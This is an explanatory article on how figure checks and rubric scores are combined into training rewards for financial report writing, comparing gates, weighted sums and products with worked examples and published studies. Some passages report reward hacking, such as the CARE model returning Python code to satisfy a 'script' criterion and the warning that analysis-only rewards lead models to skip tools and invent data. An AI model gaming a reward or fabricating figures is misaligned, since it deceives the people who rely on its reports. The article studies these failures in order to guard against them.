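# Gating or adding: how figure checks and rubric scores are combined in rewards for financial reports

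## What does a training reward for financial reports measure?

Financial institutions increasingly use language models, programs that generate text, to draft reports such as equity research, market analysis and commentary on a company's annual results. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of writing, lists Union Bank of Switzerland and the investment firm Citadel among the institutions that have built such models into their research. The drafts still contain wrong numbers and shallow analysis, and a report can have either fault without the other.

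Reinforcement learning is one way to improve the drafts. The model writes reports, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring reports more likely. The reward is the only signal at this stage of training that separates good reports from bad ones, so any quality it leaves out will improve only by accident.

### How a reward changes the model

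Several teams in finance use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Intuit, uses it to train a model that turns a business's records into a recommendation. The training loop runs as follows.

1. A prompt sets out the business's recent revenue, costs and trends, together with a goal such as raising gross profit.
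2. The model writes 12 recommendations in answer to that one prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so the 12 differ. They form the group.
3. A second language model, the judge, checks each recommendation against ten yes-or-no quality criteria. The reward is the share of criteria met, less a small penalty for overlong reasoning. A recommendation that would seriously harm the business gets a quality score of zero, whatever else it does well.
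4. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and makes the better recommendations more likely and the worse ones less likely. Then the loop starts again with another prompt.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number for each text, its advantage:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four reports on the same prompt earn rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the rewards are instead 0.62, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.58, the mean is still 0.6 but the standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are the same. A gap of 0.04 between reports therefore has the same effect on training as a gap of 0.4.

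*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says that dividing by the standard deviation distinguishes GRPO from related methods and also introduces statistical bias. Some researchers omit this step. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a variant that only subtracts the mean. The advantages in the example would then be ±0.2 in the first group and ±0.02 in the second, so the size of a gap would matter as well as its direction.

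The same advantage applies to every word of a text. If a report has one wrong figure and an excellent discussion of cash flow, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. Training can separate the two only over many samples, some with the figure right and some with it wrong, and only if the reward differs between the right and wrong samples.

When every report in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This happens whether the reports were all excellent or all failed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happens in mathematics, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Between 28% and 45% of the training batches collapsed completely, and this was not visible in the loss curves or accuracy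 figures.

### Why a report needs two graders

For some financial tasks, one kind of grading is enough. In *Fin-R1*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for financial reasoning and restricted the reinforcement learning data to objective questions with known solutions. Their reward gives one point for the required format and one for the right answer. A whole report, however, has no single right answer to compare it with.

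The figures in a financial report have right answers. In the United States, companies file their financial statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025) describes the format of those filings. Rules from 2009 require operating companies to supply the information in XBRL, a structured data language that tags each item. Amendments from 2018 phased in Inline XBRL, which puts the tags in the same document that people read. A program can therefore look up a company's revenue for a given year and compare it with the figure in a report.

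No filing contains the right answer to why margins fell, whether the fall will last, or which risk should get the most space. Competent analysts disagree about these questions, and a reader may find two different answers equally good, so a person or a model has to judge each answer.

Zhu and colleagues built this division into their benchmark. One part tests whether a model can check statements and compute indicators against a database of Chinese market data. Another asks for analysis, which judge models score on 12 expert-written indicators, including the completeness of the causal chain and the balance of the arguments. Finance-trained models such as Fin-R1 produced moderately good analysis but lacked basic auditing skills, so a high score for analysis is poor evidence that the numbers are right. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience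 validating such systems for financial institutions, similarly recommends evaluating structured tasks with fixed rules and open-ended text with expert review, rubrics or judges.

The figure check is a program that extracts the figures from a report and compares each one with a filing or other trusted data. Its result can be pass or fail, or it can be the share of checked figures that are right, called the report's figure accuracy, *c*. A report with 19 right figures out of 20 has *c* = 0.95. The check covers only the figures that the report states, so it does not penalize a report that never mentions the company's debt. The check also does not assess the conclusions the report draws from its figures, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

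The judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a good report should meet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards of this kind in medicine and science. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it is about avoiding a known pitfall. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two essential criteria and one optional one, a response that meets one essential criterion and the optional one earns 1.3 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.57. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. That version gave the strongest results overall, but it doesn't show how much each criterion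 counted. Both versions produce one overall score for the analysis, from 0 to 1, called the rubric score, *q*.

A rubric score is much less reliable than a match with a filing. Payzun and colleagues call the judge "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth" and note that long, weak answers can outrank short, accurate ones, invented citations can earn credit, and persuasive but wrong reasoning can score well. They don't measure how often these failures occur in finance.

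In the Intuit study, training raised the judge's average score from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10. Because the model had trained against that same judge, Ben Shoham and colleagues also looked for evidence that did not depend on it. They sorted each recommendation into a type of business action and used past records to estimate how gross profit had changed in businesses that took such action. The trained model ranked first of six on both measures, while the untrained model ranked last on the judge's scores and second on the profit estimates. The estimates rest on observational data and do not prove the judge wrong, but they show that a judge's ranking can differ from one based on business outcomes.

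### Baidu's reward for report commentary

In the *QianfanHuijin Technical Report*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) from Baidu's cloud division present a family of language models for finance. The last stage of the models' training includes commenting on a financial report, which the researchers say demands both numerical accuracy and analytical depth. The reward for this task uses both graders.

The rule-based verifier extracts the numerical values from the generated commentary and compares them strictly with a set of correct values extracted beforehand from the source report. Higher accuracy earns a higher reward. The verifier also enforces trade conventions, such as writing "pct" instead of a percentage sign for year-on-year changes.

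The other grader, called the LLM-based verifier, is a judge. It compares the commentary's analytical claims with the source text and penalises inferences that the source does not support. It also classifies the theme of each paragraph, such as profitability or future outlook, to check whether the structure is what a professional would expect, and it scores the style for concision and coherence. The two graders overlap a little, because a claim built on a wrong figure may lower a report's reward in both the figure check and the judge's score.

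Li and colleagues write that they "deeply integrate" the two verifiers, but they give no formula for combining them. Higher accuracy brings a higher reward, so the figure check evidently does more than pass or fail a commentary. The reward could equally be a weighted sum of the two scores, their product, or a score that is capped when accuracy is too low. These rules would train different models, and the published results do not help to choose between them because none of the benchmarks tests report commentary separately.

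In *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles trained a model to write financial research reports. Their reward gives a weight of 0.6 to a rubric evaluation and 0.4 to a judge's view of the report's coherence, its grounding in sources and the quality of the research steps behind it. Both parts rely on judgement, and no separate program checks figures against filings. Training on 172 examples raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 32.4% to 32.8%. That gain is smaller than the standard error of the starting score (0.8 points), so it is weak evidence that the reward taught the model much.

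Research outside finance supports using both kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, concludes that rubric rewards complement automatic checks even where right answers exist. One study it covers found that combining the two worked better than using either alone, but that study used automatic checks for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. A financial report contains both kinds of content, so the designer has to combine two scores for the same text into one number.

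### Four reports on one company

This example uses an invented company to compare ways of combining figure checks and rubric scores. A prompt asks the model for a report on the company's annual results. The model writes four reports, A to D, which form one group. The figure check compares each one with 20 figures from the company's annual report. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Report | Figures stated | Figures right | Figure accuracy (*c*) | Analysis | Rubric score (*q*) |
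|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | plain | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | persuasive | 0.80 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | persuasive | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | thin | 0.45 |

A is dependable and a little dull. B explains the company's year better than A does but gets one figure wrong, and the right penalty depends partly on which figure it is. C has eight wrong figures and the same rubric score as B, which can happen when a judge scores the quality of an argument without checking its numbers. D leaves out 15 of the 20 figures and matches A on figure accuracy only because *c* ignores figures that a report doesn't state.

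Most readers would rank C below A and B, but they would be less likely to agree on whether A or B is better, or on how far below them D should rank. The advantage formula requires one reward for each report, so these questions have to be settled by the rule that combines *c* and *q*. That rule therefore determines which reports the model learns to imitate.

With a gate, a report that fails the figure check gets either no reward or a reward capped at a fixed level, however good its analysis is. An additive reward counts the figure check as one weighted criterion alongside the rubric score, so strong analysis can partly make up for a wrong figure.

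## How do a gate and a weighted sum score the same report?

Every rule for combining the two graders starts from figure accuracy, *c*, and the rubric score, *q*. Some rules also need a verdict, *v*, which is 1 if the report passes the figure check and 0 if it fails. In the four-report example, a report passes only when every figure it states is right, so A and D pass while B and C fail.

With *w* as the weight on figures and *k* as the ceiling in a cap, the formulas are:

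> additive reward, graded check = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *q*
>
> additive reward, pass/fail check = *w* × *v* + (1 − *w*) × *q*
>
> veto = *v* × *q*
>
> cap = *q* if the report passes, or the smaller of *q* and *k* if it fails
>
> product reward = *c* × *q*

The table applies them to the four reports, with *w* and *k* both set to 0.3. The number in brackets is the advantage, computed with the version of the formula that divides by the standard deviation.

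| Rule | A: no errors, plain | B: one error, persuasive | C: eight errors, persuasive | D: no errors, thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, graded | 0.72 (−0.12) | 0.845 (+1.41) | 0.74 (+0.12) | 0.615 (−1.41) |
| Additive, pass/fail | 0.72 (+1.63) | 0.56 (−0.82) | 0.56 (−0.82) | 0.615 (+0.02) |
| Veto | 0.60 (+1.26) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.98) | 0.45 (+0.70) |
| Cap at 0.3 | 0.60 (+1.51) | 0.30 (−0.90) | 0.30 (−0.90) | 0.45 (+0.30) |
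| Product | 0.60 (+0.23) | 0.76 (+1.54) | 0.48 (−0.76) | 0.45 (−1.00) |

Under the graded sum, B scores highest. Compared with A, which has no wrong figures, B loses only 0.015 on figures and gains 0.14 on analysis (0.7 × 0.2). C has eight wrong figures and loses 0.12 on figures (0.3 × 0.4), but it gains the same 0.14 on analysis and so scores 0.02 higher than A. The group average falls between A and C, so training makes reports like C slightly more likely and reports like A slightly less likely.

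A larger weight on figures, *w*, changes this order. A overtakes C once *w* exceeds one third. It overtakes B to rank first only once *w* exceeds 0.8, when the analysis accounts for less than a fifth of the reward.

If the sum uses the pass/fail verdict, a failure lowers the score by 0.3 whether one figure is wrong or eight. A now leads, and even D outranks B. The veto produces the same order in this group, but it gives every failing report zero. If the judge had given C a rubric score of 0.50 instead of 0.80, B and C would still both get zero under the veto. The pass/fail sum would give C 0.35 and B 0.56, so the model could still learn to prefer the better analysis.

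When *w* is above 0.5, the pass/fail sum ranks every passing report above every failing one, as a gate does, because a passing report earns at least *w* and a failing one at most 1 − *w*. The rubric score then determines the order only among reports with the same verdict.

The veto depends heavily on where the designer sets the pass mark. If a report needed only 95% of its figures right to pass, B would earn 0.80, the highest reward in the group, and its advantage would rise from −0.98 to +1.15.

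A cap has a second setting, the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.3, B and C rank below D, but with a ceiling of 0.5 they would rank above D and still below A. A failing report whose rubric score is already under the ceiling keeps that score, so a cap preserves some differences among weak reports that a veto removes.

The product reduces the reward in proportion to the errors. B keeps 95% of its rubric score and C keeps 60%, so B ranks first and C ranks below A. Each wrong figure out of 20 lowers the graded sum by 0.015, whatever the quality of the analysis. It lowers the product by 5% of the rubric score, so reports with higher rubric scores lose more. The loss is 0.04 for a report with *q* = 0.80 and about 0.02 for D.

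For this prompt, methods that don't divide by the standard deviation give advantages between −0.115 and +0.115 with the graded sum, and between −0.26 and +0.34 with the veto. With these methods, the veto makes the update larger as well as changing its direction.

### Weighted sums in financial training

DeepFinance, a training recipe from Alibaba, is a detailed published example of an additive reward for financial reports. The documentation from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models, describes a research agent that answers questions about a stock, an industry or the wider economy. The agent gathers material with 19 tools for company data, market data and web search, then writes a report with numbered citations. Training uses GRPO, with four reports per question by default.

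The reward adds up five weighted scores and a penalty for using too few tools:

> reward = sum of (weight × score) + tool-call penalty

The weights sum to 1. ModelScope publishes two sets of default weights, one in an extract from the launch scripts and another in a table of parameters.

| Score | What it measures | How the system computes it | Weight in script | Weight in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
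| Analysis | Depth, coverage and reasoning | A judge compares the report with a reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presentation | Layout and readability | Eight ratings, added and rescaled | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Citation compliance | Whether key facts have real citations | A judge classifies sentences and citations; a formula uses the counts | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Evidence traceability | Whether each claim matches data from a tool | A judge gives a verdict on each claim; a program computes the score | 0.2 | 0 |
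| Citation audit | Whether the cited source supports the statement | A judge extracts claims and sources; rules compute the score | 0 | 0 |

Evidence traceability is the closest of the five to a strict figure check, but a language model, rather than a program, decides whether each figure matches. This judge splits the report into single claims and looks in the tool data for a passage that supports each one. Numbers and dates must appear there literally. The judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted, lacking evidence and so on, and a program turns these verdicts into a score with a fixed formula. The claims are checked against whatever the tools returned, which may or may not be a filing.

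*How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent*, a post from Alibaba's agent-building project AgentScope, explains this division of labour. When a language model assigned the scores directly, noise in the scores destabilised GRPO. Using fixed rules for the last step made the scores steadier and let the developers trace an odd score to either the extraction or the rules.

The choice between the two default sets of weights affects how much a wrong figure lowers the reward. For example, two invented reports could both score 0.6 for analysis, 0.95 for presentation and 0.9 for citation compliance, but score 1.0 and 0.5 for traceability. The script's weights give them totals of 0.78 and 0.68, but the table's weights give both 0.76, so training with the table's weights would not favour the report with better-supported claims. A wrong figure could still lower the citation score, which counts citations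 that clearly contradict the evidence, but the dedicated check would have no effect.

The tool-call penalty is the only part that needs just counting. A report written without any tool calls loses 1.0, one with one or two calls loses 0.5, and one with three or more loses nothing. The weighted scores add up to at most 1, so the reward for a report written without tool calls is never above zero. Because the penalty is subtracted, the better of two such reports still gets the higher reward. Reports with weighted scores of 0.7 and 0.4 end up at −0.3 and −0.6, whereas a veto would give both zero.

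The developers added most of this structure after a simpler reward failed. At first they rewarded only what they call analytical sufficiency, the score for depth and reasoning. AgentScope reports that some analysis rested on unreliable data and that some reports had a formal structure but little depth. The post warns that rewarding only analysis encourages a model to skip the tools and make up data. The developers then kept analysis as the core objective and added factuality, citation traceability and presentation, which they call constraints.

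In a weighted sum, though, these are only loose constraints. A low factuality score lowers the reward by an amount that depends on the weights, but it doesn't reduce the credit for analysis.

In training with a reward of this kind, the average total reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.75. The analysis score improved most, from about 0.30 to above 0.60. The citation audit, which is the factuality part, rose from about 0.60 to 0.73, while citation compliance stayed at roughly 0.90 to 0.95 and presentation above 0.95. This run's reward included the audit, so it used neither default set of weights, since both give the audit a weight of zero.

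These curves are some evidence for the additive design, because factuality improved alongside analysis. They don't show how a gate would have performed, since the developers did not train a gated version. The audit score also ended well below 1, and a weighted sum does not withhold the rest of the reward while factuality is low.

The presentation curve suggests another reason a criterion's weight may not match its influence on training. If almost every report in a group scores above 0.95 for presentation, that criterion adds nearly the same amount to each reward and has little influence, even with a weight of 0.25. A figure check that nearly every report passes would also have little influence, while one on which reports vary widely would have more than its weight implies.

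The trained model scored 0.476 on an outside test, DeepResearch Bench, compared with 0.127 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.422 for Anthropic's older Claude 3.7. It scored 0.479 on the finance questions. The gains were in comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. These results support the claim that the model writes better research reports, but they don't show whether its figures are right, because none of the four criteria measures that.

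FinanceHarness, the Google and UCLA system, also uses a weighted sum, but a judge supplies both terms. A wrong figure can lower the reward if it makes the report miss a rubric criterion, or if it affects the judge's view of grounding, which shares a weight of 0.4 with two other qualities. Training raised the score by 0.4 point overall. The score rose from 45.7% to 46.2% on criteria about facts available before a question's cutoff date, and from 11.8% to 12.1% on criteria about later events. The tools and workflows that Xiao and colleagues built around the model had already added 7.1 points without training.

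The same researchers use a gate in their evaluation. If an agent gets access to information published after the cutoff date, they invalidate the whole run. They evidently consider some faults too serious for a deduction, though not wrong figures.

### Gates in finance

In the Intuit study by Ben Shoham and colleagues, the training reward's veto applies only to harmful advice. The requirement that all stated facts come from the business's own records is one of ten equally weighted quality criteria, whose scores are added up. An otherwise perfect recommendation with an invented number therefore earns 0.9, or 0.8 if the estimated impact is also based on that number. The same judge decides the veto and scores the criteria. Output that a program cannot parse receives −0.5, which is less than harmful advice receives.

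Evaluations in finance use gates that are closer to a figure check. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 25 tasks that each require a complete financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results or values a deal. Finance professionals wrote a detailed rubric for each type of model. The rubrics grade finished work and do not serve as a training reward.

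The rubric for leveraged buyouts, which are acquisitions funded largely with debt, begins with a gate. A spreadsheet gets an automatic zero if it draws on the wrong filing, uses the wrong fiscal year or period, or mixes periods. One that passes goes on to earn points in many categories, including up to 50 for numerical accuracy:

| Historical figures in the spreadsheet | Points |
|---|---|
| All match the filings exactly, without rounding | 50 |
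| Immaterial discrepancies in minor items | 40 |
| Material errors in minor items, or several small discrepancies | 20 |
| Material errors in core items such as revenue or net income | 10 |
| Systematic problems that require extracting much of the data again | 0 |

A report with the wrong revenue therefore loses 40 points but keeps its points for valuation, debt and forecasting, while one that gives correct revenue for the wrong year loses all its points. The penalties differ because Krumdick and colleagues set them by how much work a person would need to fix the error. An analyst can replace one wrong cell but can't use a spreadsheet built on the wrong year's accounts.

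A separate benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), grades written financial reports and is more lenient about figures. It tells the judge to mark each criterion true or false independently and to accept reasonable approximations.

Experts graded 30 spreadsheets for Krumdick and colleagues. For each of ten tasks, there was one spreadsheet from a human professional, one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Their average scores were 77.2%, 70.9% and 61.8%, respectively. The results table colours a score to mark a gate failure but does not replace it with a zero. The lowest of the 30 scores is 35.3%, and the averages are plain means of the printed scores. The ranking is therefore based on additive scores, and the gate serves only as a warning.

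Applying the zeros could change such a comparison substantially. With ten tasks, replacing one score of 70% with zero lowers the average by 7 points, more than the 6.3-point gap between the human professionals and GPT-5.4.

The experts also recorded which spreadsheets would take less effort to rebuild than to correct. They identified one human version, two from GPT-5.4 and six from Opus 4.6. The additive score overstates the value of these spreadsheets, since a client would have to start again.

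Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, use caps. Their benchmark, GAUGE, asks for a complete company valuation and scores it on up to 56 points, some checked by code, some by a judge and a few by numerical rules. Each point is worth 0 for a fail, 60 for a professional pass and 100 for excellent work, and the benchmark averages them. Eight gates then apply. They detect faults such as a balance sheet that does not balance, business segments that do not add up to the company total, and citations that lead nowhere. Each gate has its own ceiling:

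> final score = the smaller of the average and the lowest ceiling among the gates triggered

Every gate check runs in code, so a persuasive memo cannot change the result. In one case, a workbook passed 96% of its points, but its balance sheet failed to balance in all five forecast years. Its average score would have been 60, the level of an adequate professional model, but the gate capped it at 40.

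Lu and colleagues tested 24 AI agents, which makes 276 pairs. Without the gates, 11 pairs would change order, and 10 of those changes would favour the agent that triggered more gates. That direction is expected, because removing a cap can only help work that had hit it. The small number of changes is more informative. The other 265 pairs would keep their order, and the gates lowered no agent's average score by more than 4.2 points.

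The human results in the same study suggest that a triggered gate is not proof of poor work. Senior analysts triggered a gate in 17% of their completed attempts, compared with 10% for the best AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yet the analysts averaged 88.3 and the agent 53.4. Lu and colleagues explain that the gates check whether a workbook follows a set structure, which generated workbooks can do exactly but hand-built ones often do not.

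A weighted sum can take off very little for a serious error. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can write journal entries for crypto-asset transactions, gives its smallest material criterion 10–15% of the weight, so an entry that fails only that criterion still scores at least 0.85. The benchmark therefore adds seven required gates. Of 1,917 attempts with a perfect rubric score, 92 (about 5%) failed at least one gate. Some of these entries had the right accounts and quantities but not the expected structure.

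In one of its tests, replacing every amount in an entry with 999.99 leaves the entry balanced, because both sides are wrong by the same amount. The entry clears every check except the gate for material correctness, which relies on the judge's verdicts. Checks that figures agree with one another are easy to automate, but they cannot replace a comparison with a filing.

### A veto in training outside finance

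The direct evidence comparing a veto with a weighted criterion in training comes from instruction following. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models with GRPO to carry out a wide range of written requests. The starting reward was the share of rubric criteria that a larger model judged the response to meet.

Their method adds criteria during training when the model finds a loophole. At each step, the judge compares the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a reference response from GPT-4.1. One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric asked only whether the output was a script. The model returned Python code. The judge spotted the trick and added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script. Li and colleagues call such additions resist criteria and give them a veto:

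> reward = share of all criteria met × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Each *s* is 1 if the response meets that resist criterion and 0 if it violates it, so one violation makes the whole reward zero. Suppose one of a rubric's ten criteria is a resist criterion. A response that violates it but meets the other nine scores 0.9 under plain averaging and 0 under the veto. A response that meets seven criteria, including that one, scores 0.7 under both methods, so the first response ranks higher only under averaging.

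Li and colleagues trained one version with the veto and another with the resist criteria counted only in a weighted average. The veto version scored higher on all three benchmarks: 5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard-2.0, 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, and 64.4 against 63.4 on FollowBench's stricter measure, the share of responses that satisfy every constraint. They attribute the difference to averaging, which lets a response make up for a violation by scoring higher elsewhere.

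The comparison supports gating, but it is limited as evidence about financial reports. The gains are modest and come from a model with 7 billion parameters, and a judge decided whether a response violated a criterion. The vetoed faults were also unusual, because each resist criterion targeted a trick that had just earned the model a high score, so there was a clear reason to penalize it heavily. A figure check would also catch ordinary slips, such as one misread number among 20, which are much more common in honest attempts at a report.

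## How much learning signal and partial credit does a gate remove?

Under a veto, a group in which every report fails the figure check contributes nothing to training. How often this happens depends on how reliably the model gets figures right. Suppose a report states *n* figures, each is right with probability *p*, and errors occur independently. A report passes only if all its figures are right:

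> chance that a report passes = *p*ⁿ
>
> chance that all *G* reports in a group fail = (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴳ

The table applies these formulas to reports with 20 figures. The last column gives the share of groups of eight in which at most one report passes.

| Chance that a figure is right (*p*) | Chance that a report passes | All of 4 reports fail | All of 8 reports fail | At most 1 of 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
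| 0.99 | 82% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 17% | 3% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 60% | 35% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 95% | 91% | over 99% |

Alibaba's DeepFinance uses four reports per question by default. Under a strict veto, a model that gets 90% of its figures right would learn nothing from 60% of these groups of four.

The last column matters because the judge's score affects the comparison only when at least two reports in a group pass. If only one of a group's eight reports passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failing report's is −0.38, whether the judge gave the passing report 0.5 or 0.9. At *p* = 0.90, three quarters of the groups therefore provide no training signal on analysis.

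Errors in real reports are not independent. A model that reads the wrong column gets many figures wrong at once, and a wrong revenue figure makes the margins calculated from it wrong too. This clustering leaves more reports free of errors, so the pass rate is higher than *p*ⁿ. Differences between filings, however, can increase the share of groups in which every report fails. If half the filings are easy (*p* = 0.99) and half are hard (*p* = 0.81), the average is still 0.90, but all eight reports fail in 44% of groups instead of 35%. Nearly all of those groups come from the hard filings, where the model most needs to improve.

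A pass/fail reward also gives no learning signal in groups where every response passes. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a group's responses all pass or all fail. Their experiment trained a small model to rewrite search queries for general-knowledge questions. They sampled eight rewrites per question from the untrained model and scored them with several rewards. A pass/fail reward differed within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 41.4% for a graded retrieval score and about 44% when they added a rubric score.

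More signal did not always produce a better model. After training with the graded retrieval score, an answer appeared in the top three results for 71.9% of rewritten questions, the same as for the original questions. Adding the rubric raised this to as much as 74.0%, and the pass/fail reward gave 68.0%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward has to vary within groups and measure something useful.

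### One wrong figure or ten

Even when some reports pass, a veto gives the same reward to a report with one wrong figure and a report with ten. Suppose eight reports have the same rubric score. One has no errors, one has one wrong figure out of 20, and six have ten wrong figures each. The veto gives all seven reports with errors the same reward.

| Report | Advantage under a veto | Advantage under the product reward |
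|---|---|---|
| No errors | +2.65 | +1.85 |
| One error | −0.38 | +1.61 |
| Ten errors (each of six reports) | −0.38 | −0.58 |

The veto discourages the report with one error as strongly as the six bad ones, while the product reward encourages it. Reports with just one wrong figure are common, making up about 31% of failing reports at *p* = 0.90. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that partial credit is especially useful early in training, when most responses are imperfect and the model needs a way to rank bad, partial and nearly complete ones.

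When the reward adds the pass/fail verdict to the rubric score, a group in which every report fails can still produce an update, because the rubric scores differ. That update improves the analysis but doesn't train the model to get the figures right.

A gate can also have a floor. Bansal and colleagues multiply their retrieval score by one factor for preserving the question's meaning, which can't fall below 0.4, and another for clean formatting, which can't fall below 0.5. Even a rewrite that fails both checks keeps a fifth of its retrieval score, so failing rewrites can still be ranked.

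### A graded penalty for wrong financial facts

The closest financial experiment compares a graded reward with one given only for error-free answers. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models at Ant Group to answer questions about financial data using retrieved documents. They call their method RLFKV.

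The checker, a language model called Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into facts with four parts: the entity, the metric, the value and the date. One example is Kweichow Moutai, basic earnings per share, 70.86 yuan, as of March 31, 2025. A fact that lacks any part is invalid. In one answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B gave the right value but the wrong date, May 15, 2025. Comparing only the values would miss this error.

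The checker compares each fact with the documents, and the reward averages two scores:

> faithfulness = e^(−η × min(number of wrong facts, γ))
>
> informativeness = 1 if the answer has at least as many facts as the untrained model's answer, otherwise 0
>
> reward = (faithfulness + informativeness) ÷ 2

Here η sets how quickly the score falls, and γ is the number of errors after which further errors don't lower it. The paper does not give their values. With η = 0.5 and γ = 5, chosen here for illustration, the faithfulness score is 1 with no errors, 0.61 with one, 0.37 with two and 0.08 with five or more. The first error lowers the score the most, as with a gate, but a second and third still lower it further. The penalty depends on the number of errors rather than their share of the facts stated, so a model can't reduce it by adding correct facts.

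Averaging the two scores gives more than 0.5 to any answer that states enough facts, because the faithfulness score never reaches zero, and at most 0.5 to any answer that states too few. An answer with enough facts but many errors therefore always outranks an error-free answer with too few. Faithfulness affects the ranking only between answers that both state enough facts or both state too few.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 4,000 examples, sampling eight answers per prompt. They tested the models on FDD, a public set of 1,461 questions about stocks, and on FDD-ANT, their own set of 2,000 questions that also covers funds and economic indicators. GPT-4o graded each answer as fully correct (100), partially correct (60) or seriously wrong (0), and also counted its facts.

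| Model and training | Faithfulness, FDD | Facts per answer, FDD | Faithfulness, FDD-ANT | Facts per answer, FDD-ANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 80.0 | 11.4 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, both rewards | 83.6 | 11.7 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, faithfulness only | 83.2 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 86.5 | 13.4 | 90.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3, both rewards | 89.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 12.3 |
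| Qwen3, faithfulness only | 89.0 | 12.0 | 91.9 | 11.2 |

Training with both the faithfulness and informativeness rewards raised faithfulness by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Removing the informativeness reward lowered faithfulness only slightly, but answers had 1.1 to 1.5 fewer facts. On FDD, both models then stated fewer facts than before training, though on FDD-ANT they still stated slightly more.

Yin and colleagues then compared their graded reward with a binary one that gave 1 to an answer without factual errors and 0 to any other. Qwen3-8B trained with the graded reward had consistently higher faithfulness on FDD-ANT, and its rewards rose more steadily and levelled off within 2,000 steps. Yin and colleagues show these results only as curves, without scores for the binary version, and do not say whether that version kept the informativeness reward. If it did, rewards for length could still differ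 in a group where every answer contained an error.

The formula would work equally well with a program that counts mismatches against filings, but the size of the benefit might differ because the checker in this study was a language model. With a binary reward, one false alarm among a dozen facts removes all of the answer's credit, while it lowers the graded reward by only one step. The graded reward's lead may therefore come partly from being less sensitive to checker errors.

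Missing dates made up 55% of the remaining errors, wrong dates 28% and numerical errors 17%. A figure check would miss most of these errors if it matched only the value and not the reporting period.

### Results that favour all-or-nothing rewards

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for instruction following. Their benchmark from Meta has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric written by a human expert, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. They compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick, which were an all-or-nothing reward (1 for meeting every criterion, 0 otherwise), a fractional reward equal to the share of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two.

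| Training reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward trains the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the benchmark measures. They add that the fractional reward may be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria.

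The result is less clear in the category scores than in the averages. The fractional reward was best by eight points on instructions carried over from earlier turns, but on complex instructions the model scored lower than it had before training. The mix's three scores average 52.8, not the printed 55.7, so it may have come last. The all-or-nothing reward still has the highest average, but the results do not establish that scores fall steadily as partial credit increases.

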